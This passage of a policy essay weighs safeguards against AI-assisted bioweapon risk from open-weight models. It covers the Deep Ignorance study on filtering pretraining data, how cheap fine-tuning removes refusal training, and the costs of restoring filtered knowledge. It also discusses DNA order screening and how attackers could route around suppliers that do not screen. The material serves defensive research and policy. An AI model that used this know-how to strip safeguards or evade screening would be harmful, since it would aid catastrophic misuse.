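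AI companies have been less willing to rely on this. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues collected several of their statements from 2025. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or use such weapons. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology as a precaution, and Google DeepMind expected that one of its next models might reach the company's warning level. All three companies were making judgements under uncertainty, and none of these statements shows that a novice had succeeded.

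Much of the disagreement depends on who is using the AI. For a beginner, the main obstacle is probably still hands-on skill. A trained biologist already has that skill and may need only specialist knowledge from outside their own field, which is what AI supplied best in the computer-based study. The laboratory trial excluded trained biologists, so it provides no evidence about them. They are far fewer than owners of gaming PCs, but a small rise in each one's chance of success could still matter because a single success would be a catastrophe.

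Better models could also lower the obstacle for beginners. A model that can diagnose a failed experiment from photographs can provide some of the guidance a supervisor would. New trials with current models are needed to test whether this is enough, ideally with more participants, since a study in which nine people succeed can detect only a very large effect.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

One response is to publish models that never learned the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AISI, tested this by filtering the text before training began. Most safeguards instead train a finished model to refuse, which leaves the knowledge in the weights, and a user can usually undo them with at most a few hundred steps of further training.

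Their full filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms associated with dangerous biology. Over 90% of documents contain fewer than two such terms and go straight into the training data. A small language model then screens the rest to determine which to remove. The whole process took less than 1% of the computation used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document flagged in the first, 8 to 9% of the total.

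They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on the unfiltered text and the others on filtered versions. They tested the models with a public set of questions about harmless biology related to biological threats. Many of the questions were too easy to game, because always choosing the longest of four answers scored 46%. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version that didn't show the choices side by side. On that version, the models trained on filtered text did no better than chance.

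The researchers next tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of the relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The models were still more than ten times as resistant as those with earlier safeguards. Further training on Wikipedia text, which quickly wore down an older safeguard, did not restore the knowledge either.

This is the most promising safeguard for home computers, because it stays in the file wherever the file goes. No one has to watch the user. But the evidence has several limits:

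- The attack took 17 hours on two datacentre processors. At $3 an hour for each, that costs about $100, so a well-funded group could try much harder.
- Filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers included it in the prompt. An older safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts how a model processes such text, blocked this. No defence survived further training and supplied information together.
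- The models were small and learned from little text by current standards. Z.ai used about 55 times as many tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash.
- The team found no loss of general ability, but its tests of general knowledge left out virology and medical genomics, which overlap with the filtered material. A filtered model would probably be less useful to a virologist.

The second limit is less serious than it sounds because, as O'Brien and colleagues note, a person who can find the right document to give to the model could also read it themselves. The model may still save time or explain the difficult parts. The researchers also suggest that closed models could keep serving legitimate scientists by being trained on filtered data, with only trusted users given access to a database of what was left out.

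Filtering training data suits biology better than it suits hacking or abuse imagery. Dangerous biology depends heavily on specialist facts, which a developer can leave out of the data. A model that repairs code well will be able to recognise flaws even if its training data didn't cover attacks, and it can improve through practice, as GLM-5.3 did. An image model can combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sex, even if its training data contained no abuse images. To prevent this, developers would have to remove one of those subjects altogether, and offenders could still train the model on their own material afterwards.

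Filtering is also a form of central control, since either the few organisations that can train large models must choose it or a government must require it.

### Screening orders for DNA

The other response is to control access to synthetic DNA rather than to the model. Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialised suppliers. A supplier that screens orders compares each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks who the customer is. If either check raises a concern, an expert reviews the order before it ships.

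Screening DNA orders works the same way whether the customer got advice from a frontier model, a model at home or a textbook. It also reveals little about anyone's private life, because it covers only people who order DNA. Suppliers can update their screening software when someone finds a gap in it, so this part of biological defence can be patched, unlike the human body.

A simple calculation shows why it could offset better AI. Suppose that an attacker needs knowledge, laboratory skill and materials, and that the chance of success is the product of the chances of getting each one:

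p = k × s × m

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone has a 10% chance of having the knowledge to make a biological weapon, a 10% chance of having the skill and a 50% chance of getting the materials. If these chances are independent, the chance of having all three is 0.5%. A local model that raises the chance of having the knowledge to 50% raises the combined chance to 2.5%. Screening that cuts the chance of getting the materials to 10% brings it back to 0.5%. The three chances are not truly independent, because a model that supplies knowledge might also help with the laboratory work. Still, an obstacle that AI can't remove limits the damage it can do by removing others.

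The main weakness of screening DNA orders is that some suppliers don't do it. Suppose that suppliers with 95% of the market screen their orders and catch 90% of dangerous ones. If attackers chose suppliers at random, screening would stop about 86% of them. If half of them knew which suppliers didn't screen and ordered from those, it would stop only about 43%. Voluntary screening therefore protects much less than its market share suggests, and a legal requirement in one country doesn't bind suppliers elsewhere. Laboratories could also bypass suppliers by making DNA on their own machines, which is why Bostrom suggested leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. Governments would at least be regulating manufacturers of a physical product, who are far easier to find than copies of a model file.

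### How the answer differs by harm

The value of central control depends on what one success costs, how quickly defenders can respond and whether attackers still need something physical:

| Harm | Cost of one success | How fast defence adapts | Physical chokepoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins through software flaws | Usually limited to one organisation, occasionally billions of dollars | Days for a browser, months or years for a hospital | None once the attacker has the model |
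| AI-generated abuse imagery | Lasting harm to a child, repeated with each new image | Platforms can remove known copies, but new ones are easy to make | None for making images |
| A pandemic pathogen | Possibly millions of deaths | Months for a vaccine, longer to vaccinate people | Synthetic DNA, other materials and equipment |

Central control over the production of abuse imagery has already failed, so governments have to rely on ordinary criminal law and on pressuring the sites that spread it.

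Biology gives the strongest reason to control models before release, although the evidence that AI helps novices in a laboratory is still weak. Defence is slow. British regulators approved the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and that was exceptionally fast. Vaccine developers can't use the months between a closed model and its open-weight equivalent to prepare for a pathogen nobody has seen. Those months are more useful for the general preparations Toner recommends, including DNA screening. A government that delays a model's release but leaves screening voluntary loses much of the benefit of the delay.
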